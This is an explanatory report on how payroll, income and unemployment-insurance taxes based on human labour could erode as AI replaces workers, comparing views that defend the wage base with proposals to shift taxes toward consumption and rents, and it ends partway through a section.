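# Taxes and subsidies based on human labour when AI replaces workers

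## How governments tax and subsidise by counting workers

Taxes and subsidies based on human labour depend on how many people an employer has, how many hours they work or how much they earn. The best known is the payroll tax, which employers, workers or both pay on wages, usually to finance pensions and health insurance. Income tax on pay is another. Governments also consider jobs and payroll when they decide which firms get grants and tax credits, and how large these should be. A measure's labour base is the quantity it uses, whether wages, hours or number of workers.

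AI systems now do work that firms used to pay people for. A firm that buys an AI service instead of hiring someone owes no payroll tax on the purchase, withholds no income tax and adds no jobs to its headcount. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* described legislators in several countries looking for something else to tax, with little agreement on how to define it. Instead of labour, governments could measure consumption, profits, computing power, electricity or tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process and providers use for billing.

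### Headcount, hours and the wage bill

Headcount is the simplest measure. Denver charges employers a few dollars a month for every employee who earns more than a small minimum, and many American states and cities promise companies tax relief in return for a stated number of jobs. A headcount gives part-time and full-time workers the same weight, so some rules use hours. Under the US rules on which employers must offer health insurance, anyone who works at least 30 hours a week counts as full-time. A tax credit for small employers divides the total hours a firm pays for by 2,080, the hours in a full working year, to get a number of "full-time equivalents". Under Germany's short-time work scheme, the state pays workers part of the wages they lose when a firm cuts their hours to avoid cutting jobs.

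Most of the revenue, though, comes from taxes on the wage bill. Employers already record the wage bill in currency, and it grows with both pay and employment.

Once machines take over part of the work, it matters whether a tax or subsidy is based on headcount, hours or wages. Suppose a company replaces ten clerks on $50,000 each with AI software and two engineers on $250,000 each. Its headcount and hours fall by four-fifths, but its wage bill stays at $500,000. A subsidy based on the number of jobs would shrink or end, while a flat tax on wages would raise the same amount as before.

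### Payroll tax, withholding and unemployment insurance

Few payroll taxes are that flat. In the United States, Social Security, the federal pension and disability programme, takes 6.2% of pay from the worker and another 6.2% from the employer, up to a yearly ceiling. The ceiling for 2026 is $184,500 (Bloomberg Tax, *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026*, 2025), so a worker owes at most $11,439 in Social Security tax that year. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, takes 1.45% from each side without a ceiling, and high earners pay an extra 0.9% on pay above a threshold. For most employees, the two programmes together take 15.3% of wages, split equally between worker and employer.

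Ten clerks on $50,000 each bring Social Security $62,000 a year. Two engineers on $250,000 each bring it about $45,800, because $65,500 of each salary is above the ceiling on taxable pay. Social Security can therefore lose about a quarter of its income from a firm that shifts pay towards a few highly paid people, even if the firm's total wage bill stays the same.

The ceiling also depends on wages. The Social Security Administration derives it from the national average wage, which it calculates from employers' filings, with a two-year lag, according to the Society of Actuaries' *Social Security Changes for 2026*. The 2026 ceiling reflects the rise in the average from $66,621.80 in 2023 to $69,846.57 in 2024. The ceiling rises again in 2027, to $192,300, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027* (2026). If AI held down average pay, the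 ceiling would rise more slowly, and a larger part of high salaries would escape the tax.

US law reserves payroll taxes for particular programmes: Social Security, Medicare's hospital insurance and unemployment insurance. Payroll taxes supplied 90% of the income of the federal old-age pension fund in 2024, according to Deloitte's *How AI will reshape employment taxes and public revenues* (2025), so a fall in wages affects funding for pensions before it affects funding for programmes such as defence. The legal split between worker and employer matters less than it seems, because employers pass their half on to workers as lower wages, according to research cited in *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?* by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank.

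Employers also collect income tax on pay by withholding it before the worker receives the money. A new employee fills in a form about marital status, dependants and other income. The employer uses that form and official tables to work out the income tax due on each payslip, deducts it together with the worker's payroll tax, and adds the employer's own payroll tax. The employer sends the total to the Treasury every month or every few days, depending on its size. After the end of the year, it reports each worker's pay and deductions to the worker and the government, which makes it hard to hide wages from the tax authority. The worker then files a return to claim a refund or pay the difference.

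Unemployment insurance is the one large US payroll charge that responds directly to layoffs, through a system called experience rating. Each state keeps an account for every employer, adding the contributions the employer pays and subtracting the benefits its former workers draw. Under the most common formula, the state divides the balance by the employer's average taxable payroll and applies a schedule that assigns higher tax rates to lower ratios. Most European countries charge employers a uniform rate instead, although France introduced a limited form of experience rating in some industries in 2022.

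A hypothetical firm has 100 employees in a state that taxes the first $10,000 of each worker's pay, so its taxable payroll is $1 million. Over the years it has paid in $300,000 and its former workers have drawn $200,000. The remaining $100,000 is 10% of taxable payroll, and at that ratio the state's schedule sets a tax rate of, say, 2%, or $20,000 a year. The firm then lays off 20 people, who draw $8,000 each. Its balance falls to minus $60,000, and the state raises its rate to the maximum, say 8%, or $64,000 a year on the 80 remaining workers.

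If the firm lays off 90 people instead, it pays the same top rate but on only $100,000 of taxable pay, so it owes $8,000, less than half of what it paid before the layoffs. Experience rating therefore penalises layoffs by firms that keep most of their staff, but hardly penalises a firm that replaces nearly everyone.

### Why states chose wages

States chose to tax wages for political as well as practical reasons. Otto von Bismarck's government in Germany set up compulsory insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884 and old age in 1889, and financed it largely with contributions from employers and workers. Wages were a suitable base because the insurance replaced lost earnings and employers already kept pay records. The United States made a similar link in the Social Security Act of 1935, with a payroll tax that began in 1937 at 1% each from employers and workers on the first $3,000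 of pay. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that Americans regard the resulting benefits as something workers have earned, which gives Social Security and Medicare a political protection that other benefit programmes lack. They add that pensions were also meant to draw older workers out of the labour force, because jobs were scarce in the 1930s. Income tax took longer to reach ordinary pay. Abraham Lincoln signed the first federal income tax, 3% on incomes above $800, to fund the Civil War, as Angelo (2026) recounts in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*. Until the Second World War, only a well-off minority owed income tax. War finance then raised the number of people who owed it from about four million in 1939 to more than forty million in 1945. In 1943 Congress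 made employers withhold the tax, because collecting a lump sum from that many wage earners each spring would have been impractical.

### How much revenue rests on labour

US federal receipts reached a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year ending 30 September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Published figures for labour's share of federal receipts range from two-thirds to 84%, depending on what one counts.

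The highest figure, 84% of federal revenue in 2024, comes from Price and Suresh (2026), *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the RAND Corporation research institute. They count all individual income and payroll tax, and describe both as collected from labour income. That is too broad, because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains, rents and the profits of unincorporated businesses. *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, a blog essay by View from the Peak, cites a Tax Policy Center estimate that capital gains and dividends alone brought in about $271 billion of income tax in 2025, roughly a tenth of all income tax revenue.

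Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that taxes on labour supply about three quarters of federal revenue. By their count, payroll taxes supply about 36% and individual income taxes about 49%, but a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. Excluding that fifth leaves about 39%, which brings the total to about 75%. This total still includes tax on pensions, which retired people go on paying whether or not AI takes anyone's job.

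The tax that employers withhold is the closest thing to a direct measure of tax on current pay. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses the budget for the US Congress, reports it monthly. In CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), withheld taxes from October to April came to $2,228 billion, or 67% of total receipts of $3,320 billion. All individual income and payroll taxes together came to 85% in the same months, so the gap between 67% and RAND's 84% arises almost entirely because the two figures count different taxes. Withholding is an imperfect measure because it includes some tax on pensions and some that the Treasury later refunds, and omits what self-employed people pay directly. It is still a better guide than RAND's figure to the revenue AI could put at risk, because that figure includes taxes on investment income, which would probably rise if AI shifted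 income from workers to shareholders.

The CBO expects corporate tax to raise $404 billion in 2026, compared with $1.8 trillion from payroll tax, Bloomberg Government reports. From October to April, companies paid $197 billion in corporate tax, slightly more than the $190 billion the government collected in customs duties.

Other rich countries also rely on taxing labour, to different degrees. In the United Kingdom, income tax and national insurance (the British payroll tax) made up 42% of government tax revenue in 2024/25, according to *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Social contributions alone account for about 40% of tax revenue in Japan, 37% in France and 35% in Germany, according to Deloitte, though the German figure includes other employment taxes. Bloomberg Government puts income tax at 46% in Canada and 52.4% in France, but the French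 figure almost certainly includes social contributions, which would make up most of it by Deloitte's figure.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the American two-thirds, which covers only federal revenue. American states and cities rely heavily on sales and property taxes, so labour supplies a smaller share of all US taxes than of federal ones. Most other rich countries have a national value-added tax (VAT), a tax on final consumption that businesses collect in stages, each reclaiming the tax it paid on its own purchases.

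In 2025, income tax and social contributions took 35.1% of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage across the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that this was the highest level since 2016. Governments' dependence on taxing labour has been growing. The OECD (2025) found that social contributions rose as a share of national output in 26 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024, and that income tax revenue rose in 28, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures.

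### When income moves out of wages

An effective tax rate is the tax paid, after deductions and credits, as a share of the income or cost it falls on. It can differ widely from the statutory rate. The top US income tax rate is 37%, but the Treasury puts the average federal rate on labour, including payroll tax, at 17%. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* cites this figure against proposals to tax AI. Companies pay 21% on profits, and shareholders pay up to 23.8% on long-term gains. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) adds that people hold much of their capital through tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

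The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. Its level depends on the statistics. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, note that the series from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics shows labour's share falling from nearly two-thirds in the 1950s to about half, while their own reading of the national accounts leaves capital with only 17 to 24%. For public budgets the important thing is what a change in the share does to revenue. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, start from an accounting identity in which every item is a share of the economy's total value added:

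deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − consumption tax − other taxes, net of other spending

The capital share is the share of income that does not go to labour. When one percentage point of income moves from labour to capital, the government loses tax on that point at the labour rate and gains tax on it at the capital rate. If those effective rates were 35% and 20%, a two-point fall in the labour share would cost the government 0.3% of value added each year. If the rates were equal, the shift would cost nothing, however many people lost their jobs, provided that total income did not fall and other spending stayed the same. However, the identity treats all capital income alike, and the example of a single job shows that where the money goes matters as much as the rates.

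### A $100,000 worker and a $30,000 AI service

An unmarried American employee without children who earns $100,000 in 2026 costs the employer $107,650, including the employer's 7.65% payroll tax but not health insurance or other benefits. The employer and employee together pay $15,300 in payroll tax.

Subtracting the standard deduction of $16,100 leaves the worker with $83,900 of taxable income. KPMG's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) sets out the inflation-adjusted 2026 brackets for single taxpayers. The first $12,400 is taxed at 10%, the next $38,000 at 12% and the remaining $33,500 at 22%, which gives $1,240, $4,560 and $7,370, or $13,170 in all. The federal government therefore collects about $28,500 from this job, or 26% of what the employer pays. That is well above the Treasury's 17% average because this worker earns more than most and claims no dependants.

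Now the employer replaces the worker with an AI service at $30,000 a year. Wages and service fees are both deductible business costs, so the firm's deductions change by the difference between them. The firm saves $77,650. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies the economic effects of AI, simulates an average OECD country in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues). The paper distinguishes three places where such savings can go: domestic profits, companies abroad and lower prices.

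| Who ends up with the $77,650 | Federal tax on it at first | Change from the worker's $28,500 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer, as profit | about $16,300 | −$12,200 |
| Customers, through lower prices | $0 | −$28,500 |
| A foreign AI supplier, through a higher fee | $0 | −$28,500 |

If the employer keeps the saving, it pays 21% tax on it, and the Treasury recovers a little over half of what it lost. To recover all of it, the Treasury would have to tax this profit at 36.7%. Price and Suresh similarly find that, across the economy, corporate rates would need to roughly double to match the rates on labour.

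The employer may lose the saving to competition. If rival firms buy the same service and cut their prices, the employer has to cut its prices too, and its profit returns to where it was. Households then have $77,650 more to spend on other things, but the federal government has no general consumption tax to collect on that spending. A VAT would add no revenue in this first round either, because buyers would pay less VAT on the cheaper product and more on whatever they bought with the difference. When the customers are businesses, the saving raises their profits, and the first row of the table applies to them. The lost revenue can also exceed all of the worker's tax. Price and Suresh consider highly capable AI that anyone can use at close to the cost of running it. They expect new competitors to undercut many existing firms, whose old profits, and the tax on them, would disappear too.

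In the third row, the AI supplier has market power. It knows that a worker would cost the employer $107,650, so it raises its fee from $30,000 to just below that. The employer deducts the whole fee, shows no extra profit and pays no extra tax. The supplier's home country may tax the gain. Most leading AI companies are American, so this case is less likely for the United States but close to the norm for most other countries. Those countries would often lose more tax per job as well. At the OECD average of 35.1%, a job that cost $107,650 would have yielded about $37,800. Bastani and colleagues add that income paid abroad also escapes the consumption tax, because its owners spend it elsewhere.

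The three rows differ in who captures the rent. Economists divide the return on an investment into a normal return, which is the minimum an investor needs to invest, and rent, which is anything above that. If the employer spent $50,000 on fitting the AI service into its business and needed 8% a year to justify the outlay, $4,000 of the annual saving would be normal return and the other $73,650 would be rent. The employer keeps that rent only until competitors can copy the change. The rent then passes to customers, unless the supplier captures it first. Korinek and Lockwood consider rents attractive to tax because the investment would go ahead anyway, though they concede that telling rent from normal return is hard in practice.

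The example covers only the first round of payments, and several omitted factors would shrink the loss. The most important is the worker's next job. If it paid $70,000 a year, the government would collect $10,710 in payroll tax and $6,570 in income tax, or about $17,300 in total. In the first case, the $16,300 of corporate tax would bring this to $33,600, more than the government collected before the replacement. In the other two cases, the government would still collect about $11,200 less than before.

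Shareholders may pay tax as well. After corporate tax, the employer has about $61,300 left from the saving. If it paid all of that to shareholders who owe the top rate of 23.8%, the Treasury would collect another $14,600. Total tax on the profit would then be $30,900, again more than the tax from the worker's job. Michel argues on the same basis that capital and labour bear roughly similar taxes, since the combined top rate on corporate equity is about 40%, against 40.8% on wages. In this example, that holds only if at least five-sixths of the payout goes to shareholders who pay the full rate at once. Pension funds and endowments do not pay that rate, and investors can defer tax on rising shares for years by not selling them.

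An American supplier that receives the $30,000 fee pays corporate tax on its profit, and its engineers pay tax on their salaries. However, much of the fee may go on chips and electricity.

Government spending also rises when a worker finds no new job, because they draw unemployment benefit and may need public health insurance. Dynan and colleagues note that people with fewer years of earnings qualify for smaller Social Security pensions. Decades later, those smaller pensions offset some of the lost payroll tax, unless Congress changes the formula to protect these workers.

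The salary in the example matters too, because income tax is progressive. The same calculation for a single worker on $40,000 gives about $8,700 of federal tax, or 20% of what the employer pays. For one on $300,000 it gives about $100,600, or 32%, even though Social Security tax applies only to earnings below a ceiling. Replacing one lawyer or software engineer on $300,000 therefore costs the Treasury as much as replacing eleven or twelve people on $40,000. Price and Suresh expect the loss of highly paid office jobs, which AI systems can already do in part, to reduce federal revenue out of proportion to the number of people affected.

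## The view that labour income will remain a sound tax base

One replaced worker can cost the US Treasury tens of thousands of dollars a year, but the total loss stays small if most displaced workers soon find other jobs at similar pay, as several Washington policy groups expect. Long (2026) argues this in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours fast adoption of new technology. The Tax Foundation, which generally wants lower taxes on investment, takes a similar position. So does Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director who now heads the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. ITIF and the Tax Foundation expect AI to disrupt particular occupations, but neither thinks governments should redesign the tax system on the assumption that wages will shrink.

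### Why displaced workers would keep paying tax

The main argument is historical: industrial machinery, computers and the internet each eliminated some kinds of work, and the workers moved into other occupations, including new ones the technology created. ITIF expects AI to follow the same pattern. When AI makes a service cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and the firms that receive the money need staff, who pay tax on their wages. Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that AI was unlikely to displace people more broadly and quickly than the economy could handle. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told the same outlet that AI had so far made employees more productive rather than replacing them.

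*Workforce in motion*, a study for the consultancy McKinsey by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), gives this view qualified support. It estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 60% of the growth could be in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs, while more than 70% of the decline could be in the worst-paid two-fifths, which would be good for tax revenue. But about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Workers pay little tax during long retraining, such as the three years a clerk might spend qualifying as a nurse.

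History is a good guide only if people remain better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new work. The power loom replaced weavers but could not do the bookkeeping for the larger textile firms that followed, whereas a general-purpose AI system may be able to do both the old task and the new one. Employment could also recover without restoring the tax base if the new jobs pay less than the old ones. According to Bloomberg Government, the CBO said in a 2024 report that revenue could fall if workers stayed out of work or took lower-paid jobs, but that new tasks could make up the loss.

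Ageing populations strengthen the case in some countries. Participants at a KPMG roundtable in February 2026 noted that the working-age population will shrink in many rich countries, so automation may fill vacancies rather than displace large numbers of people. If a German care home buys a machine because nobody applied for the job, the government loses no taxpayer. They also pointed out that ageing leaves fewer workers for each pensioner. Payroll taxes would therefore come under strain in these countries even if AI displaced nobody.

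Defenders of the present system also argue that it already taxes the income AI creates. "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them," Holtz-Eakin said. In the Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu points out that corporate income tax already applies to AI companies' profits, and that the CBO expects faster productivity growth to raise revenue and cut deficits. But Muresianu cautions that AI might only make the CBO's existing forecasts come true, since they already include productivity growth of 1.5 to 1.7% a year.

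Muresianu still recommends a VAT, arguing that consumption taxes do less economic damage than income taxes whatever effect AI has. The article also recommends reducing or abolishing experience rating in unemployment insurance, which makes employers wary of hiring people who might not stay, such as those changing careers. Weakening or removing this deterrent makes sense if the case for the labour base depends on displaced workers finding new jobs.

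ITIF objects more strongly to moving taxes towards capital, arguing that higher taxes on investment income would slow spending on AI and research. It notes that American semiconductor companies spend about 17.7% of their revenue on research and development.

### ITIF's model

ITIF built a simple model to estimate how far the labour share would have to fall before the government collected less money than it does now. The model starts in 2023, or Year 0, with a labour share of 57%. Federal revenue averages about 17% of GDP, and GDP was about $27.7 trillion, so revenue in Year 0 is $4.7 trillion. GDP then grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, about 4.5% a year including inflation. If the labour share stays at 57%, revenue rises to $4.9 trillion in Year 1.

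ITIF next lowers the labour share one percentage point at a time and subtracts the tax on the missing pay, at an average labour tax rate of 17%, until revenue drops below $4.7 trillion:

revenue = GDP × (revenue as a share of GDP − labour tax rate × fall in the labour share)

Because both percentages in the brackets are about 17%, each percentage-point fall in the labour share reduces revenue by 1%, while a year of growth raises it by 4.5%. Revenue therefore ends Year 1 slightly above its starting level if the share falls four points, and slightly below it if the share falls five points, to 52%. Growth accumulates, so in later years the share has to fall further to bring revenue below its starting level.

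| Year | GDP | Revenue if the labour share stays at 57% | Labour share at which revenue drops below $4.7 trillion | Revenue at that share, as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $27.7 trillion | $4.7 trillion | – | 17.0% |
| 1 | $28.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | 52% | 16.2% |
| 5 | $34.5 trillion | $5.9 trillion | 37% | 13.6% |
| 10 | $43.0 trillion | $7.3 trillion | 21% | 10.9% |

If the labour share fell to 52% and stayed there, revenue would be back above $4.7 trillion by Year 2. ITIF considers a fall to 21% close to implausible because, by its figures, the share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023.

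The arithmetic is correct, but the test is very easy to pass. Revenue of $4.7 trillion buys less each year as prices rise, and roughly half of the 4.5% growth is inflation. Real growth is about 2%, so a fall of two points in one year, or 18 points over ten, would be enough to reduce what the revenue can buy.

Even if revenue kept its purchasing power, it would not keep up with most public spending, because public employees' pay, health care and new pensions tend to become more expensive as the economy grows. At ITIF's own tax rate, a five-point fall in the labour share reduces revenue by 0.85% of GDP, or about $246 billion in Year 1. In Year 2, revenue returns to its old dollar level because the economy is bigger, but it is still 0.85% of GDP lower than it would have been. In Year 10, a government still collecting $4.7 trillion would have $2.6 trillion less than if the labour share had not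 fallen.

The 17% tax rate may also be a little low. It implies that labour supplies 57% of federal revenue, but withheld taxes alone supply about 67%. A rate of about 20% would match that figure, and a five-point fall in the labour share would then reduce revenue by 1% of GDP.

ITIF could reply that its model already exaggerates the loss, because it treats income that leaves wages as untaxed. If the government collected 10% on that income as profit, the five-point fall would cost 0.35% of GDP instead of 0.85%. This is fair if the money becomes taxable profit within the country.

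ITIF could add that AI powerful enough to cut the labour share by five points in a year would surely make the economy grow faster than it did between 2004 and 2024. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) calculate for the Yale Budget Lab that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, though by less if more of the gains went to capital. Losses are much larger in fiscal models that assume more displacement.

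The 2026 fiscal year shows the strength and weakness of ITIF's benchmark. Federal receipts reached a record while the official labour share was at or near its lowest level on record, so revenue in dollars can grow as labour's share falls. But the government still ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* uses scenarios from Dynan and colleagues to argue that debt would keep rising even with strong growth from AI.

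### How much the labour share has fallen

The labour share looks stable or sharply lower depending on how statisticians measure total income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares workers' pay and benefits with the output of businesses outside farming. By this measure, the share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), and averaged 61.7% in the 1990s and 55.5% from the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department divides pay and benefits by the gross income of the whole economy and gets 49.6% for the same quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

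The Tax Foundation prefers to measure labour's share of net income, which excludes depreciation (the value that buildings and equipment lose as they age) and taxes on production. Muresianu puts this share at around 70% since 1940. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, finds it close to its historical average of 69%.

The net share is the better guide to how workers and owners divide the income they can spend, but the tax base can shrink even when the net share is steady. Suppose depreciation rises from 12 to 16 of every 100 dollars of output, because firms buy more equipment that wears out quickly, and workers still receive 70% of the rest. Their pay falls from $61.60 to $58.80. The lost $2.80 does not become taxable profit, since firms deduct depreciation. AI chips and software lose value much faster than factories, so heavy investment in AI could widen the gap between the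 gross and net shares.

The labour share has recently fallen much faster than ITIF's long-run average of 0.1% a year. The official share was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and 0.8 points lower a year later. The comparison is rough because statisticians revised the data in September 2026. Even so, the fall is far smaller than five points, and at ITIF's tax rate it would reduce tax revenue by about 0.14% of GDP. Pay can also rise while the labour share falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay and benefits rose 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter.

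None of these figures measures how much of the decline AI caused. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, dated the start of the fall to 2001, long before modern AI systems. Barr said that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the fall. He listed technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power as possible causes of the rest. The decline was particularly steep over the past year, which is consistent with an effect of AI but does not prove it.

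### What has happened to jobs and pay

Evidence on employment is also mixed. Muresianu cites an unemployment rate of 4.4% and calls the labour market stronger than in most of the 2010s. The clearest sign of trouble is in office work. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 growth path. This is the main finding of *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

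Those 1.5 million "missing" jobs are the gap between measured white-collar employment and its trend line. Measured white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. If every missing job had paid $100,000 and nobody had found other work, the Treasury would lose about $43 billion a year, or 0.8% of its receipts. Many of these people presumably work elsewhere, so the true loss is probably smaller.

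*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. It compares occupations with different exposure to AI, using monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the less exposed ones, even after the researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assists the worker, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies. This is good evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring, though it does not show how many of the young people found jobs in other occupations. Young workers also earn less than experienced ones, so the immediate loss of tax is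 small. The loss would grow if they never got the experience that leads to higher pay.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, finds almost the reverse. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. Where AI use was high, real wage growth fell 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable loss of jobs. Both results can be true if firms hire fewer beginners in some occupations and hold down pay in others, because job losses confined to the youngest workers may not show up in an occupation's total. Lower pay would reduce wage taxes without affecting employment figures, but so far the amounts are small. The study estimates the lost labour income at $28 billion a year. At ITIF's 17% rate, that is less than $5 billion of tax, or under 0.1% of federal receipts.

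## The view that taxes should move to consumption, profits and rents

Many economists who expect AI to shrink the wage base would rely more on general taxes rather than create a tax on AI. A general tax on spending or profit reaches income from AI along with all other income, and lawmakers do not have to define AI to collect it. Some economists favour taxes on consumption and rents, while others would raise taxes on corporate profits, capital gains and large fortunes.

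*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) makes the fullest case for consumption taxes. Korinek held an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis. The paper considers machines that can do essentially all paid work, physical as well as mental, and describes the change in two stages. In Stage 1, human labour matters less and less, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, a growing share of output goes to autonomous AI systems instead of human consumption.

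| | Tax on wages | Tax on consumption | Tax on the normal return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | main role | supporting role | supporting role |
| Stage 1 | irrelevant | main role | supporting role |
| Stage 2 | irrelevant | irrelevant | main role |

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily throughout, wherever tax authorities can identify them.

### The most that a tax on wages can raise

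In their model, capital receives a share *a* of output and workers receive the rest, 1 − *a*. The responsiveness of labour supply, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which people work more when their after-tax pay rises by 1%. A higher tax rate takes more of each wage, but people then work less. Hourly pay rises as labour becomes scarcer, which makes up part of the loss. Revenue peaks at this tax rate:

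tax rate = 1 / (1 + e(1 − a))

Multiplying that rate by labour's share of output gives the most the tax can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = (1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

Suppose *e* is 0.5. If capital's share is 0.4, the revenue-maximising rate is 77% and the tax raises about 46% of output. If capital's share rises to 0.8, the revenue-maximising rate rises to 91%, but the tax raises only about 18% of output. The maximum revenue as a share of output approaches zero as capital's share approaches 1.

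Federal, state and local governments in the United States together collect about 25% of GDP. By this formula, a wage tax alone could no longer raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%. The share is now around half by official measures, well above that limit. But raising 25% of GDP at the limit would take a tax rate of almost 90%, and wages would stop being an adequate base well before any government tried that.

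The formula measures revenue relative to output. If AI made the economy several times larger, taxes on a small labour share could still raise more dollars than taxes on wages do today. Korinek and Lockwood accept this, but they expect wider inequality to give governments a reason to look for other revenue anyway.

### Why consumption would replace wages

A VAT raises the same amount whether people or machines do the work. Suppose a design studio sells a $5,000 job to a household in a country with a 20% VAT. The studio pays a designer $3,000, buys $1,000 of software and keeps $1,000 as profit. It charges the household $1,000 of VAT, subtracts the $200 of VAT it paid on the software and sends $800 to the tax authority, while the software supplier sends the other $200.

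The studio then replaces the designer with another $2,000 of AI services. Its supplier now sends the tax authority $600 in VAT and the studio sends $400, so the total is still $1,000. Revenue from a payroll tax at the American rate of 15.3% would have fallen from $459 to zero.

Korinek and Lockwood prove a more general result. The people in their model differ in how productive they are and in how much wealth they start with. A constant consumption tax at rate *t* affects them in the same way as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on their existing wealth, both at the rate *t* / (1 + *t*). For a 25% consumption tax, that rate is 20%. Someone with $200,000 in savings and $800,000 of future wages, valued in today's money, has $1 million to spend. With a 25% consumption tax, that buys $800,000 of goods. A 20% tax on the savings and the wages also leaves $800,000.

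A worker without savings can buy the same amount under a 20% wage tax as under a 25% consumption tax. If wages later disappear, however, only the consumption tax still raises revenue, because people pay it when they spend their wealth. While wages still matter, the best policy in Korinek and Lockwood's model is to keep raising the consumption tax, and to compensate workers with lower wage taxes or even wage subsidies, until starting wealth no longer determines who is worse off. They treat this as a direction for policy because the implied rates can be impractically high.

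In the extreme case of an economy with no wages, a consumption tax of 900% would take 90% of everyone's purchasing power, and the government could pay the money back in equal amounts. A high enough rate would make everybody's consumption nearly equal without giving anyone a reason to save less. In reality, people would evade such a tax or make more things at home.

Those limits lead Korinek and Lockwood to reconsider the usual advice to tax all goods at the same rate. A uniform tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed, so some households wash by hand when a machine would serve them better. Governments can reduce such distortions by taxing different goods at different rates. At today's tax levels this is rarely worth the extra administration, but the waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so it could be worthwhile if consumption taxes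 rose much higher. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing easily monitored digital services at higher rates than goods that are easy to sell on the black market. Taxes on tokens also fit their approach, provided that only final consumers pay them.

The model leaves out foreign trade. This is a serious gap for most countries, because profits paid to a foreign AI supplier escape their consumption taxes too. Job losses can also weaken the consumption tax base at home. Price and Suresh point out that most American households fund their spending from wages, so large job losses could reduce that spending and hurt other businesses.

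### Why normal returns should go untaxed and rents should not

The two camps disagree mainly about whether to tax the normal return, the minimum return an investor needs to go ahead. Korinek and Lockwood would leave it untaxed in Stage 1 because taxing it penalises people for waiting to spend. Suppose two people each have $100 left from their wages. One spends it at once. The other invests it at 5% a year and has $432 after 30 years. A 30% tax on the yearly return slows the growth to 3.5%, leaving the saver with $281, or 35% less, while the spender pays nothing. A 25% consumption tax would reduce what each of them can buy by 20%, whenever they spend.

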